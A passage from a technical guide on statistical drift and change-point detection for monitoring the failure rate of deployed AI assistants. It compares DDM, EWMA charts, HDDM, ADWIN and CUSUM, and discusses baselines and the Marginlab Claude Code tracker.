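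The lifetime average does reach its limit after about 12,600 more conversations, by which time the limit has fallen to 2.28%. Each new conversation adds a little evidence, which the average keeps but the window discards after 500 more conversations. Twelve or thirteen days is slow, but for a small, lasting fault it may be better than an alarm that depends on chance. A longer window would also detect the fault but would respond more slowly to the jump to 6%. Adaptive windows, which grow while nothing seems to change, are designed to avoid this trade-off.

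Slow drift also reduces the advantage of recent data. Suppose the failure rate climbs from 2% to 6% in a straight line over 10,000 conversations. The window and the EWMA both lag behind the true rate by about 250 conversations, half the window's length, but most of their delay comes from their high limit, which the true rate itself does not pass until about 4,700 conversations into the climb. The lifetime average lags much further behind but has a lower limit, so it crosses only about 130 conversations after the others. With 100,000 conversations before the climb instead of 10,000, it would cross about 8,300 conversations into the climb.

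An average that favours recent data helps a lot if an operator is worried about bad updates, which usually take effect at once. For slow decline, the benefit depends on how much older data the lifetime average includes.

### DDM: a lifetime average with resets

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, keeps the lifetime average but restarts it after every alarm. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) proposed it in *Learning with Drift Detection* for classifiers that learn from a stream of examples and find out after each prediction whether it was right. After $i$ predictions since the last reset, DDM has an error rate $p_i$ with standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It remembers the pair $p_{\min}, s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and it has two levels:

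$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}\ \text{(warning)}, \qquad p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}\ \text{(drift)}.$$

When the error rate reaches the drift level, the system trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls before reaching that level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm. The owner of a support assistant can't retrain it from a few hundred conversations, but it is sensible to start by reading the ones that arrived between the warning and the drift detection.

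Between resets, DDM behaves like any lifetime average, so the longer a system has worked well, the more slowly DDM detects a change. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that DDM can become insensitive over long periods. In the running example, assume that DDM recorded its lowest value just before the failure rate jumped from 2% to 6%. The expected error rate then reaches the drift level after about 740 conversations if there were 10,000 before the change, and after about 2,250 if there were 100,000.

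DDM also needs care just after a reset. Gama and colleagues use a normal approximation that they consider adequate above 30 examples, which is reasonable for the error rates they had in mind. At a failure rate of 2%, however, there is a 55% chance that the first 30 conversations all pass. Both recorded minima are then zero, so the next failure sets off an alarm. An operator with rare failures should collect about 1,000 conversations before recording a minimum or testing for drift.

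### The EWMA chart: a recent average against a long-run one

Ross and colleagues wanted a detector whose false-alarm rate the user can choose. They run two averages side by side. The EWMA $Z_t$ estimates the current error rate, and a lifetime average $\hat p_{0,t}$ estimates the rate before any change. The chart raises an alarm when

$$Z_t > \hat p_{0,t} + L_t\,\sigma_{Z_t},$$

where $\sigma_{Z_t}$ is the standard deviation of the EWMA, calculated from $\hat p_{0,t}$. The multiplier $L_t$ takes the place of a fixed "three standard deviations". Ross and colleagues simulated many streams to find which multiplier gives a chosen average run length at each error rate, and fitted polynomials to the results so that a running monitor can look the value up instantly. This is a real improvement over earlier detectors. They found that settings of a rival method which gave one false alarm per 600 observations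 on one dataset gave one per 285 on another.

Their published settings do not suit rare failures, though. They recommend λ = 0.2, which gives an effective sample size of only 9. After a long run of passes, one failure lifts the average from about 0 to 20%. At a failure rate of 2%, their polynomial for an average run length of 400 gives an alarm limit of 19.9%. Every failure would therefore set off the alarm, about once every 50 conversations.

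The published polynomial for a run length of 1,000 can't be right either. At an error rate of 10%, it gives a multiplier of 1.9, which is lower than the 2.2 published for a run length of 100. The multiplier should be higher, because a longer run length means rarer false alarms and so requires a higher limit. An operator who wants such a chart should choose a much smaller λ and repeat the simulation, which is not difficult for a stream of zeros and ones.

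The lifetime average also keeps absorbing data after the change, so its distance from the recent average grows at first and then shrinks as the lifetime average catches up. With 10,000 conversations of history and λ = 0.004, the expected distance peaks at 89% of the gap between the old and new failure rates, which leaves plenty of time for an alarm. With 500 conversations of history, it peaks at 37%. For a jump from 2% to 6%, that is about 1.5 percentage points, which is below the three-standard-deviation limit of 1.88 points. The limit also widens as the new data raises the baseline. If the chart misses the change around the peak, the baseline soon moves close to the new failure rate and the change becomes harder to detect.

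### HDDM: guarantees that do not depend on the distribution

DDM and the EWMA chart both use the variance formula for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. The method of Frías-Blanco and colleagues, HDDM, assumes only that the values are independent and lie within known bounds, so it also works for a judge's scores on a five-point scale. The unweighted version splits the stream into $n$ earlier and $m$ later values and compares their plain averages. For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray by chance, gives the difference needed for an alarm:

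$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right)\ln\frac1\alpha}.$$

If the failure rate has not risen, the probability that the measured increase exceeds ε in any one comparison is at most α. The same inequality limits the probability of missing a rise larger than ε. Repeated comparisons need a further correction because the bound of α applies to each comparison separately.

The weighted version compares two EWMAs. Its bound comes from McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, and replaces $1/n + 1/m$ with the sums of the squared weights. Once both averages have settled, each sum is λ/(2 − λ), and the difference needed is

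$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\ln\frac1\alpha}.$$

These guarantees delay detection when failures are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for a failure rate of 50%, at which a single outcome has about 13 times the variance that it has at 2%. With α = 0.001 and the split exactly at the jump from 2% to 6%, the unweighted version needs about 2,750 conversations after the change before the expected difference reaches ε. The lifetime average, with its three-standard-deviation limit, needed less than half as many.

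The weighted version may not detect the jump. The manual page for a Python implementation, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_W*, lists defaults of λ = 0.05 and α = 0.001. With these settings ε is 0.42, so the failure rate would have to rise by 42 percentage points for the expected difference to reach the bound. Lowering λ to 0.004 reduces this to 12 points, still three times the rise in the example. To reach 4 points, each EWMA would need an effective sample size of about 4,300. Anyone who installs a ready-made detector should do this calculation first to check that the detector can pick up the relevant change.

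### Tests on sudden and gradual changes

The original papers tested their detectors on small classification problems, mostly artificial ones. Gama, Medas and colleagues used eight artificial datasets, seven with sudden changes and one with a gradual change. For a decision tree on a dataset called SINE1, where the right answers are suddenly reversed, DDM reduced the final error rate from 49% to 8%. On the gradual dataset, CIRCLES, it reduced the tree's error rate from 20.5% to 10.9% but made almost no difference to a neural network (23.3% to 22.5%) or a perceptron, a simpler model (41.0% to 41.3%). DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have changed. A single dataset is weak evidence of how well DDM handles gradual change, and the tests measured the retrained model's accuracy, which doesn't show how long detection took.

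Ross and colleagues simulated 10,000 streams for each sudden change they tested. In one set of streams, the correct answers were reversed after 200 observations, and the EWMA chart raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 52% to 90%, about as much as two other detectors did. The best false-alarm rate depended on when the change came. When it came after 50 observations, a chart set to average 100 observations between false alarms did slightly better than one set to average 600. The order was often reversed when the change came after 200 observations, because false alarms from the more sensitive chart had already caused good models to be discarded.

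Ross and colleagues also tested a gradual change, in which the chance of a reversed answer rose from 0 to 1 over 100 observations. On one dataset with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a rival method that compares an older model with one trained on recent data reached 87% accuracy, and the EWMA chart reached 82%. With the simpler classifier, the difference was only one point. They conclude that the rival method is better for gradual drift, although it needs more computing and offers no control over false alarms.

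For HDDM, Frías-Blanco and colleagues recommend the unweighted version for sudden changes and the weighted one for gradual changes. Later papers, including *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), often repeat this advice. But Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, found that the weighted version detected both kinds of change faster. They generated streams of 100,000 examples. One dataset had four sudden changes, and another had three gradual changes, each spread over roughly 500 examples. The results below are for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model.

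| Detector | Mean delay, sudden | Changes found, of 4 | False alarms per stream | Mean delay, gradual | Changes found, of 3 | False alarms per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 193 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 446 | 2.96 | 0.33 |
| HDDM, unweighted | 84 | 3.96 | 0.48 | 296 | 2.98 | 0.17 |
| HDDM, weighted | 36 | 4.00 | 1.77 | 259 | 2.95 | 0.05 |

The recommendation makes more sense if false alarms matter as well as delay. The weighted version of HDDM detected sudden changes more than twice as fast as the other version, but gave over three times as many false alarms. On gradual changes it was slightly faster and gave fewer false alarms, although delays varied considerably between runs. DDM did worse than both versions of HDDM on both kinds of change.

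Pesaranghader and colleagues also developed a method that weights the outcomes inside a sliding window. On CIRCLES, it detected changes after 69 examples on average when the weights grew exponentially towards the newest outcome, and after 72 when they grew linearly. The exponential weights also produced more false alarms, 0.36 per stream compared with 0.27. The method had the shortest delays on the gradual changes, but Pesaranghader and colleagues had chosen its window lengths to suit the artificial datasets, while they ran DDM and both versions of HDDM on default settings.

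None of these delays applies to a support desk. When the right answers are reversed, a classifier that was wrong 17% of the time is suddenly wrong about 83% of the time. Any detector with a short memory, including weighted HDDM with its threshold of 42 points, finds a change that large within a few dozen examples. A rise from 2% to 6% is much harder to detect, and these tests include no comparable change.

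The real datasets in this literature are little help in judging drift detectors. Both Ross and colleagues and Gama, Medas and colleagues used Australian electricity prices and reported higher accuracy with their detectors, but nobody knows when, or whether, those data drifted. On that dataset and two others, Pesaranghader and colleagues retrained a classifier every 100 examples without a detector and got the best or second-best accuracy. Successive examples often have the same right answer, so frequent retraining raises accuracy even if every alarm that triggers it is false.

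### The lifetime average as a baseline

A recent average needs a baseline for comparison, and the lifetime average suits this purpose because it changes slowly. If the baseline is an average over $N$ earlier conversations with the same failure rate as the $W$ conversations in the window, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is $\sqrt{1 + W/N}$ times that of the window's average alone. A baseline of 10,000 conversations adds only 2.5% to the noise of a 500-conversation window. Using another window of 500 as the baseline would add 41%, and the operator would have to raise the limit or accept more false alarms.

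The number of observations needed for a reliable average depends on what the operator assumes about the failure rate. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues calculate from Hoeffding's inequality that 18,444 observations put an average within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% probability, whatever that rate is. If the operator assumes a rate near 2%, the ordinary variance formula gives about 750. But an error of one point is too large for a 2% baseline, and getting within a quarter of a point takes about 12,000 observations by the same formula.

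The baseline should exclude the conversations under test, or a fault will slowly become part of what counts as normal, as in the EWMA chart. It should also exclude periods when the system was different. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues warn that the first part of a record can strongly influence a lifetime error rate. If the assistant failed in 5% of its first 2,000 conversations and in 2% of the next 8,000, its lifetime average is 2.6%, which matches neither period. For a 500-conversation window, three standard deviations above that average is 4.7%, compared with 3.9% if the calculation uses the current 2% rate. The baseline should therefore begin after the improvement.

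## Choosing the recent window and the baseline

An operator who compares recent outcomes with a baseline has to decide how far back the recent window goes and which past outcomes count as normal. The length of the recent window limits how small a change the comparison can detect. The baseline determines how long a lasting change stays detectable and whether a slow change can be detected at all.

### What 50 test runs a day can detect

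Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of AI developers, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the share it solves. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that Marginlab built the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. The tracker uses the ordinary command-line version of Claude Code, so a fault in either the model or the product around it can lower the score.

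At the end of January 2026, the tracker's baseline pass rate was 58%, and the rates over three windows were lower. The table compares Marginlab's thresholds for a significant change with those from the plain binomial formula.

| Window | Runs | Pass rate | Fall, in points | Marginlab's threshold | Plain formula | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 50% | 8 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 19.5 |
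| 1 week | 250 | 53% | 5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 days | 655 | 54% | 4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Only the 30-day fall was significant, although it was the smallest of the three. The plain formula for the threshold is

$$\Delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{W}},$$

where $p$ is the baseline pass rate and $W$ the number of runs in the window. If the pass rate has not changed, chance moves the measured rate further than Δ, up or down, in about 5% of windows. Because $W$ is under a square root, an operator needs four times as many runs to halve the threshold.

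The threshold is smaller than the change that a window can reliably detect. If the true fall equals the threshold, the measured fall exceeds it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a multiplier of 2.80 instead of 1.96, which gives the last column of the table. With that multiplier, a fall of two points would take about 4,800 runs to detect, or more than three months at 50 runs a day.

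Marginlab's thresholds for the longer windows are about a tenth lower than the formula gives. Its later thresholds for Opus 4.6 show the same pattern, at 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The 13.8-point threshold implies a pass rate near 50%, and at that rate the formula gives 5.2 points for 350 runs and 2.6 for 1,400.

A low threshold matters here because the 30-day fall barely exceeded the plain threshold. The formula also assumes that the baseline of 58% is exact. If the baseline came from $N$ earlier runs, the threshold grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+W/N}$, as for any comparison of two averages. The fall of four points would be significant only if $N$ were at least about 5,500, or 110 days of testing. With a baseline of 655 runs, the threshold would be 5.3 points.

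### Whether 50 tasks are enough

In a Hacker News discussion of the tracker, reproduced on frontpage, ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, objected that much of the movement in the score could come from using only 50 tasks and testing once a day. ofirpress would use 300 tasks and average five or ten runs of the whole set each day. That would take 1,500 to 3,000 task runs a day and, by the plain formula, give a threshold of about 2.5 points or less.

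How much this objection matters depends on what the operator wants to know. If the question is whether Claude Code has become worse at these 50 tasks, repeated runs are more informative than the plain formula implies. Some tasks pass nearly every time and others nearly always fail, so the total varies less from day to day than it would if every task had the average pass rate. If differences between tasks account for a share ρ of the variance in individual results, the threshold is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

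In an analysis of 52,104 attempts at the tasks of another benchmark, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* gives values of 0.5 to 0.8 for a closely related measure of how consistent an agent is across repeated attempts. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold would be 9.7 points for a day, 4.3 for a week and 2.7 for 30 days. The weekly fall would then be significant as well. (This might seem to explain Marginlab's lower thresholds for the longer windows, but it should lower the one-day threshold too.)

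Repeated runs help much less in testing whether Claude Code has become worse at programming in general. Suppose a fault makes it always fail on 7% of the programming tasks developers might give it. A random set of 50 tasks would contain three or four of these on average, but there is a 13% chance that it would contain one or none. Running the same 50 tasks every hour would not change that. A set of 300 would contain about 21 and almost never fewer than ten. The Terminal-Bench analysis shows the same problem in ranking agents. Treating all attempts as independent makes the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be, and the benchmark has too few tasks to separate many of the agents.

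Testing several times a day also measures the effect of server load at different hours. The co-author suggested that overloaded servers could cause some of the variance. A tracker should arguably count this effect, since users experience it too, but one batch a day at a fixed hour measures it only at that hour.

### Could a two-day fault explain the fall?

In the same discussion, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team reported that the company had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The tracker's figures are enough to check whether this fault explains the 30-day result.

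A pass rate of 54% in 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes than 58% would give. If the fault affected the batches of 26, 27 and 28 January, which is 150 runs at most, the pass rate on those days would have to have fallen to about 40% to explain all 26. But over the last week's 250 runs, Claude Code was only 12 or 13 passes short. If that week included the faulty days, the fault can have caused at most about half of the 30-day shortfall.

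The other 405 runs came before the fault and had a pass rate of about 54.6%. That is 3.4 points below the baseline, or 1.4 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Without the shortfall in the last week, the 30-day rate would have been about 56%, and the fall would not have been significant. So the fault may have pushed the result over the threshold, but it was too short to have produced the whole fall. (All these numbers come from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.)

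### Running several windows at once

A long window can detect a small, lasting change but dilutes a brief one. Suppose a fault affects $d$ consecutive runs and lowers their pass rate by $\delta$, and a window of $W$ runs ends when the fault does. If the window is no longer than the fault, every run in it is affected. If it is longer, the fault lowers the window's average by only $\delta d/W$. Dividing the expected fall by the window's standard deviation, with $v = p(1-p)$, gives

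$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{W}}{\sqrt v}\ \text{ for } W \le d, \qquad \frac{\delta d}{\sqrt{vW}}\ \text{ for } W \ge d.$$

The first expression grows with $W$ and the second shrinks, so the fault is easiest to detect with a window of the same length. For example, if Claude Code drops 15 points during a three-day fault, the expected fall at the end of the third day is 2.1 standard deviations in the one-day window, 2.9 in the weekly one and 1.8 in the 30-day one. For a lasting drop of 5 points, the expected falls in the same windows are 0.7, 1.6 and 2.6 standard deviations once the windows contain only affected runs.

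Nobody knows in advance how long a fault will last, so it makes sense to run several windows of different lengths. Each can be twice as long as the one before, because some window will then always be within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the fault's length, and the expected fall in standard deviations will be at least 84% of its best possible value. Ten such windows, starting at 100 interactions, reach 51,200.

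The online shop's support assistant has a normal failure rate of 2%, and three windows are enough to cover a wide range of changes. Each limit below is three standard deviations above the normal rate.

| Window | Time at 1,000 conversations a day | Limit | Failure rate detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | half a day | 3.88% | 4.7% |
| 5,000 | 5 days | 2.59% | 2.8% |
| 50,000 | 50 days | 2.19% | 2.24% |

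The last row is optimistic because it assumes the baseline is known exactly. An operator with only 50,000 earlier conversations for comparison would have to raise the limit from 2.19% to about 2.27%. With a few months of data, lengthening the window soon brings little benefit because the baseline is as noisy as the window.

Using several windows also makes a false alarm more likely. Three comparisons, each at the 5% level, can have up to a 15% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep the total below 5%, the operator can test each at 1.67%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39. Marginlab's 30-day threshold would then be about 4.1 points, or 4.6 by the plain formula, and the January fall would no longer be significant. This correction is stricter than necessary because the windows overlap and tend to raise false alarms together. But it doesn't account for Marginlab repeating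 the tests every day, which calls for a further adjustment.

### ADWIN: a window that sets its own length

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a method in which the data determine the length of the window, so the user does not have to guess how quickly changes will happen. The method, ADWIN, works as follows for a stream of outcomes or scores between 0 and 1:

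1. Add the newest outcome to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with $n_0$ outcomes and a newer part with $n_1$, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than a bound $\varepsilon$ at any split, drop the oldest outcomes and test again, until no split exceeds the bound.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so the window grows by one.

The bound depends on the size of both parts. With $n = n_0 + n_1$ and $m = 1/(1/n_0 + 1/n_1)$, it is

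$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}.$$

The user chooses a small probability δ, and the $n$ inside the logarithm corrects for testing about $n$ splits. Bifet and Gavaldà prove that if the true rate has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN shortens the window at a given step with probability at most δ. They also prove that if the true average rates of the two parts differ by more than 2ε at some split, ADWIN shortens the window to the newer part or less with probability at least 1 − δ.

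This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, so it has the same weakness as HDDM when failures are rare. Suppose the support assistant's failure rate jumps from 2% to 6% after 10,000 conversations, and δ = 0.01. The expected difference does not reach the bound until about 9,900 conversations after the change. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second bound for practical use, which includes the variance $\sigma^2$ of the outcomes in the window:

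$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

It rests partly on a normal approximation, so the proof does not carry over exactly, but it is far more sensitive to rare failures. The expected difference now reaches the bound after about 900 conversations. This number stays almost the same even with 100,000 conversations before the change, so a long history does not slow ADWIN down as it does a lifetime average. A fixed window of 500 would still be much faster, at about 235 conversations.

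ADWIN is slower than the fixed window because it needs stronger evidence. In this example, the first term of its bound alone is 5.4 standard deviations of the difference, compared with three for the fixed window. The stricter bound accounts for the thousands of splits that ADWIN tests, and it also makes false alarms rarer than the formal guarantee requires. As with HDDM, the guarantee applies to each step separately, so with δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps a day it does not rule out frequent false alarms. An operator who needs a definite average run length should still simulate the monitor on a stream with no change.

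The length of the history matters more for small changes. If the assistant's failure rate rises from 2% to 2.5% after 10,000 conversations, the expected difference never reaches ADWIN's bound, however long the fault lasts, because 10,000 conversations don't establish the old rate accurately enough. After 100,000 conversations at 2%, ADWIN would need about 51,000 more, or seven weeks of traffic, to detect the same rise.

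Testing every split of a long window after every interaction would also require a lot of computation. Bifet and Gavaldà's more efficient version, ADWIN2, groups old outcomes into blocks that become larger with age, and tests only the splits between blocks. The number of blocks grows with the logarithm of the window's length.

When ADWIN shortens the window, most of the remaining data comes from after the change, so its average estimates the new failure rate. The point where ADWIN cuts the window also roughly dates the change. But because ADWIN discards the older data, the new failure rate becomes the baseline, and there may not be another alarm if nobody acts on the first. An operator who uses ADWIN should log every cut and keep a separate record of the old rate.

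### Slow drift and a baseline that moves with it

A moving baseline covers the period just before the recent window. It needs no maintenance and adapts to changes in traffic, but it also adapts to deterioration. Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 conversations, and the operator compares the most recent 500 conversations with the preceding 5,000. The midpoints of the recent window and the baseline are 250 and 3,000 conversations old, so their average failure rates differ by the drift over 2,750 conversations, which is about 0.28 percentage points.

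That gap stays at 0.28 points for as long as the drift continues. The limit for this comparison is about 2 points, so the drift is very unlikely to trigger an alarm, even though the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4% over 20,000 conversations, or 20 days.

In general, for a drift of $s$ per interaction, a recent window of $W$ interactions and a baseline of $B$, the gap settles at

$$s\left(g + \frac{W+B}{2}\right),$$

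where $g$ is the number of interactions left out between the two periods. Leaving out 17,000 conversations would bring the gap up to the limit. Such a baseline is more than two weeks older than the window, which makes changes in traffic a more likely explanation for any difference.

With a fixed baseline, the gap between the baseline and the recent window keeps growing as the system drifts. If the operator compares the same 500-conversation window with a fixed rate of 2%, the window's expected value reaches the alarm limit after about 19,000 conversations. With a 5,000-conversation window and a fixed baseline of 10,000 earlier conversations, this takes about 9,800, and the true rate is then still just under 3%. Detecting slow drift quickly therefore requires a longer recent window as well as a fixed baseline. ADWIN, starting from 10,000 conversations at 2%, would take about 20,000 to drop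 any old data.

A moving baseline can also hide an abrupt change. For example, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026 and kept it at that setting for five weeks. A monitor that compared each week with the previous one would have had two weeks to detect the drop in quality. By 17 March, both weeks would have been at the lower setting, so the comparison would no longer have shown the drop, though the setting remained for three more weeks.

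### When a fixed baseline raises too many alarms

A fixed baseline has the opposite problem in a system whose behaviour is supposed to change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents based on GPT-4o-mini, each with its own database of questions and answers. At every step the agents asked each other questions and stored the replies. The answers to ten of the 50 questions changed from time to time, so an agent had to keep learning to stay accurate. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is chance level.

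At each step, Helm and colleagues measured how similar the agents' answers were to one another and to answers from other times, and reduced these measurements to a single number for the whole system. They set limits at two and three standard deviations from that number's average over a reference period. One version used a fixed reference period, from step 100 to step 300, and the other used the 200 steps before the current one.

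With the fixed baseline, the number drifted below its old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although the agents were only learning normally, whereas with the moving baseline it stayed mostly within the limits. Helm and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs a moving baseline if the agents learn from a changing environment. They also find that a moving baseline can miss slow, deliberate change.

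They prove that if the monitored values are independent and shift once by a fixed amount, a monitor with a moving baseline of $w$ steps can detect the shift better than chance only during the next $w$ steps. After that, the baseline contains only shifted values, and the comparison is the same as before the change. CUSUM does not avoid this. With a moving baseline it keeps the evidence gathered during those $w$ steps but gains no more, and with a fixed baseline it accumulates changes from normal learning as if they were faults.

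Helm and colleagues compared the two baselines in a simple simulation with one kind of agent, and they acknowledge that its values are not independent, although the proof assumes they are. They also calculated their summary number from the whole record at once. A live monitor would have to fix the calculation method in advance, using data from a reference period, so even a monitor with a moving baseline would partly depend on a fixed baseline.

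The false alarms also depend on what the monitor measures. Helm and colleagues' number shows that the agents' answers have changed, but not whether they have become better or worse. With a failure rate, a fall is an improvement, so the monitor can test only for increases. It will then raise no alarm if the support assistant learns from experience and its failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, even with a fixed baseline.

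A monitor that still uses the old baseline will, however, miss a later return to 2%, because 2% is normal by that baseline. The operator should therefore lower the baseline once an improvement has lasted, and raise it only by an explicit decision. Lowering it needs as much care as raising an alarm, because an operator who always uses the best 5,000 conversations on record will pick a lucky period, and ordinary performance will then look like a decline. A better method is to confirm the improvement on one set of conversations and calculate the new baseline from the next set.

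### Resetting the baseline at each release

A new model or prompt often has a different failure rate, so many operators will want a new baseline for each release. But if the failure rate rises from 2% to 4% on release day and the baseline restarts that morning, the monitor will treat 4% as normal and won't detect the increase. The operator should first compare the new release with the old one's baseline, and reset the baseline only after deciding that the result is acceptable.

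A reset also leaves the monitor with little data. At 1,000 conversations a day, a new baseline of 10,000 takes ten days to collect. With weekly updates, the baseline never exceeds 7,000 conversations, and the operator compares one week with another. The limit of three standard deviations is then 0.71 percentage points. If each update raises the failure rate by 0.2 points, none of these weekly comparisons is likely to show the change, even though ten updates double the rate from 2% to 4%. If the operator compares against the original release instead, the expected rise exceeds 0.71 points at the fourth update.

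Two baselines are worth keeping. One covers the current release and is used to detect faults that appear while that release is in use. The other is older and changes only after someone has reviewed it. The older baseline also helps when a provider updates its model unannounced. Its main weakness is that the mix of traffic may have changed since, so the comparison should use the same task types in both periods and give them the same weights.

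### Frozen and continually updated monitors

When a monitor is itself a trained model, choosing between a fixed and a moving reference means choosing whether to keep training it. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested both options with robots in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*. Their monitor was a small neural network that used the internal signals of a robot's control model to estimate, during each attempt at a task, whether the attempt would fail. One version stayed frozen after its initial training. The other recalculated only its last layer after every attempt, once the outcome was known.

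The monitor recalculates the last layer by fitting it to all outcomes so far, with older ones discounted exponentially, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original layer. The penalty keeps the monitor close to its initial training while there are few new outcomes, and its influence shrinks as outcomes accumulate.

Jadhav and colleagues scored the monitors by the probability that a failed attempt received a higher risk score than a successful attempt at the same task, with 0.5 being chance. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms under four control models, switching the task or the version of the control model without warning. After a switch, the frozen monitor scored 0.536 on average and the updated one 0.656, and the updated one did better for every control model. It also did better, by only 0.02 to 0.05, on four of five sets of simulated tasks with changes such as dimmer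 light, a moved camera or worn parts. On the fifth set, which used a control model the researchers had trained themselves, the two monitors did not clearly differ (0.656 for the updated monitor and 0.663 for the frozen one).

Resetting the monitor after a change was less successful. In the simulations, a monitor that retrained on recent attempts whenever it detected drift did worse than the frozen one on every set. On the real recordings, a full reset at the true moment of the switch scored 0.613, better than staying frozen but worse than gradual updating. Jadhav and colleagues planned this last comparison after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence. Still, it fits the concern that resetting a baseline at each release can backfire, because a few new outcomes are often a worse guide than old data that may be partly out of date.

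An operator could treat a failure-rate baseline in the same way. For instance, they could count the old release's 2% failure rate as 2,000 conversations' worth of evidence about the new release. If they accept the new release and 3% of its first 1,000 conversations fail, the new baseline is (2,000 × 2% + 1,000 × 3%)/3,000, or about 2.3%. The baseline moves towards the new release's rate as more conversations arrive.

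Unlike a drift monitor, the robot monitor predicts which attempts will fail. A version that adapts well to a worse control model gives no indication that the control model has become worse, so the operator still has to track the failure rate separately. Even the updated monitor's score of 0.656 means that when a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the successful attempt received the higher risk score about one time in three.

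Jadhav and colleagues also adjusted the alarm threshold during use, aiming for false alarms on 10% of successful attempts. They changed it only after successes, since an alarm during a failed attempt is not false. When they updated it after every attempt instead, failures also affected the threshold, so it was set for the wrong rate. In simulation, updating only after successes kept false alarms near the target except when two changes happened at once.

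## Running change-point detection on the failure stream

Unlike a sliding window, CUSUM (cumulative sum) does not require the operator to choose a window length. It keeps a single running number that rises with each failure, falls slightly with each success, and never drops below zero. The operator must instead decide in advance which failure rate is normal and which would count as a fault.

### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

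Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of outcome $x$ before a change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. The logarithm of their ratio is positive for outcomes that the change makes more likely and negative for the others. CUSUM adds these logarithms up, starting from $S_0 = 0$:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right).$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

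Suppose the online shop's support assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 6%. Each failure then adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.099, and each success subtracts 0.042, because ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042. At a 2% failure rate the average step is

$$0.02 \times 1.099 - 0.98 \times 0.042 \approx -0.019,$$

so the sum tends to fall back to zero. At 6% the average step is +0.027, and the sum climbs.

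The first twelve marks from the assistant's record were 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0. The sum stays at zero for three conversations and jumps to 1.10 at the first failure. Five successes bring it down to 0.89, the second failure raises it to 1.99, and the last two successes bring it down to 1.91. It would return to zero after 46 more conversations without a failure.

The floor at zero lets CUSUM react quickly after a long uneventful period. Without it, 10,000 normal conversations would lower the sum to about −189. If the failure rate then rose to 6%, the sum would need about 7,000 conversations just to return to zero, and a lifetime average has the same problem.

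*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that $S_t$ is also the largest total you can get by starting the sum at any past conversation and adding up to the present, or zero if every such total is negative. So CUSUM in effect tests every possible starting point for the fault, but stores only one number. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* describes this as a "sliding window with random size", since only the outcomes since the last reset count.

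With a threshold of 9.21, for example, any of the following would raise an alarm:

| Failures since the last reset | Conversations since the last reset, at most | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 | 36% |
| 20 | 326 | 6.1% |
| 40 | 873 | 4.6% |

A severe fault needs only a short stretch of evidence, and a milder one needs a longer stretch.

### Choosing the threshold

Veeravalli and Banerjee give two results for setting $h$. The average run length is at least $e^h$, and for a large threshold the detection delay is roughly $h/D$, where $D$ is the average step after the change. $D$ is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence that sets the shortest achievable delay. An operator who wants an average run length of at least 10,000 conversations can therefore use $h$ = ln(10,000) = 9.21. The delay for a rise to 6% is then about 9.21/0.0267, or 344 conversations.

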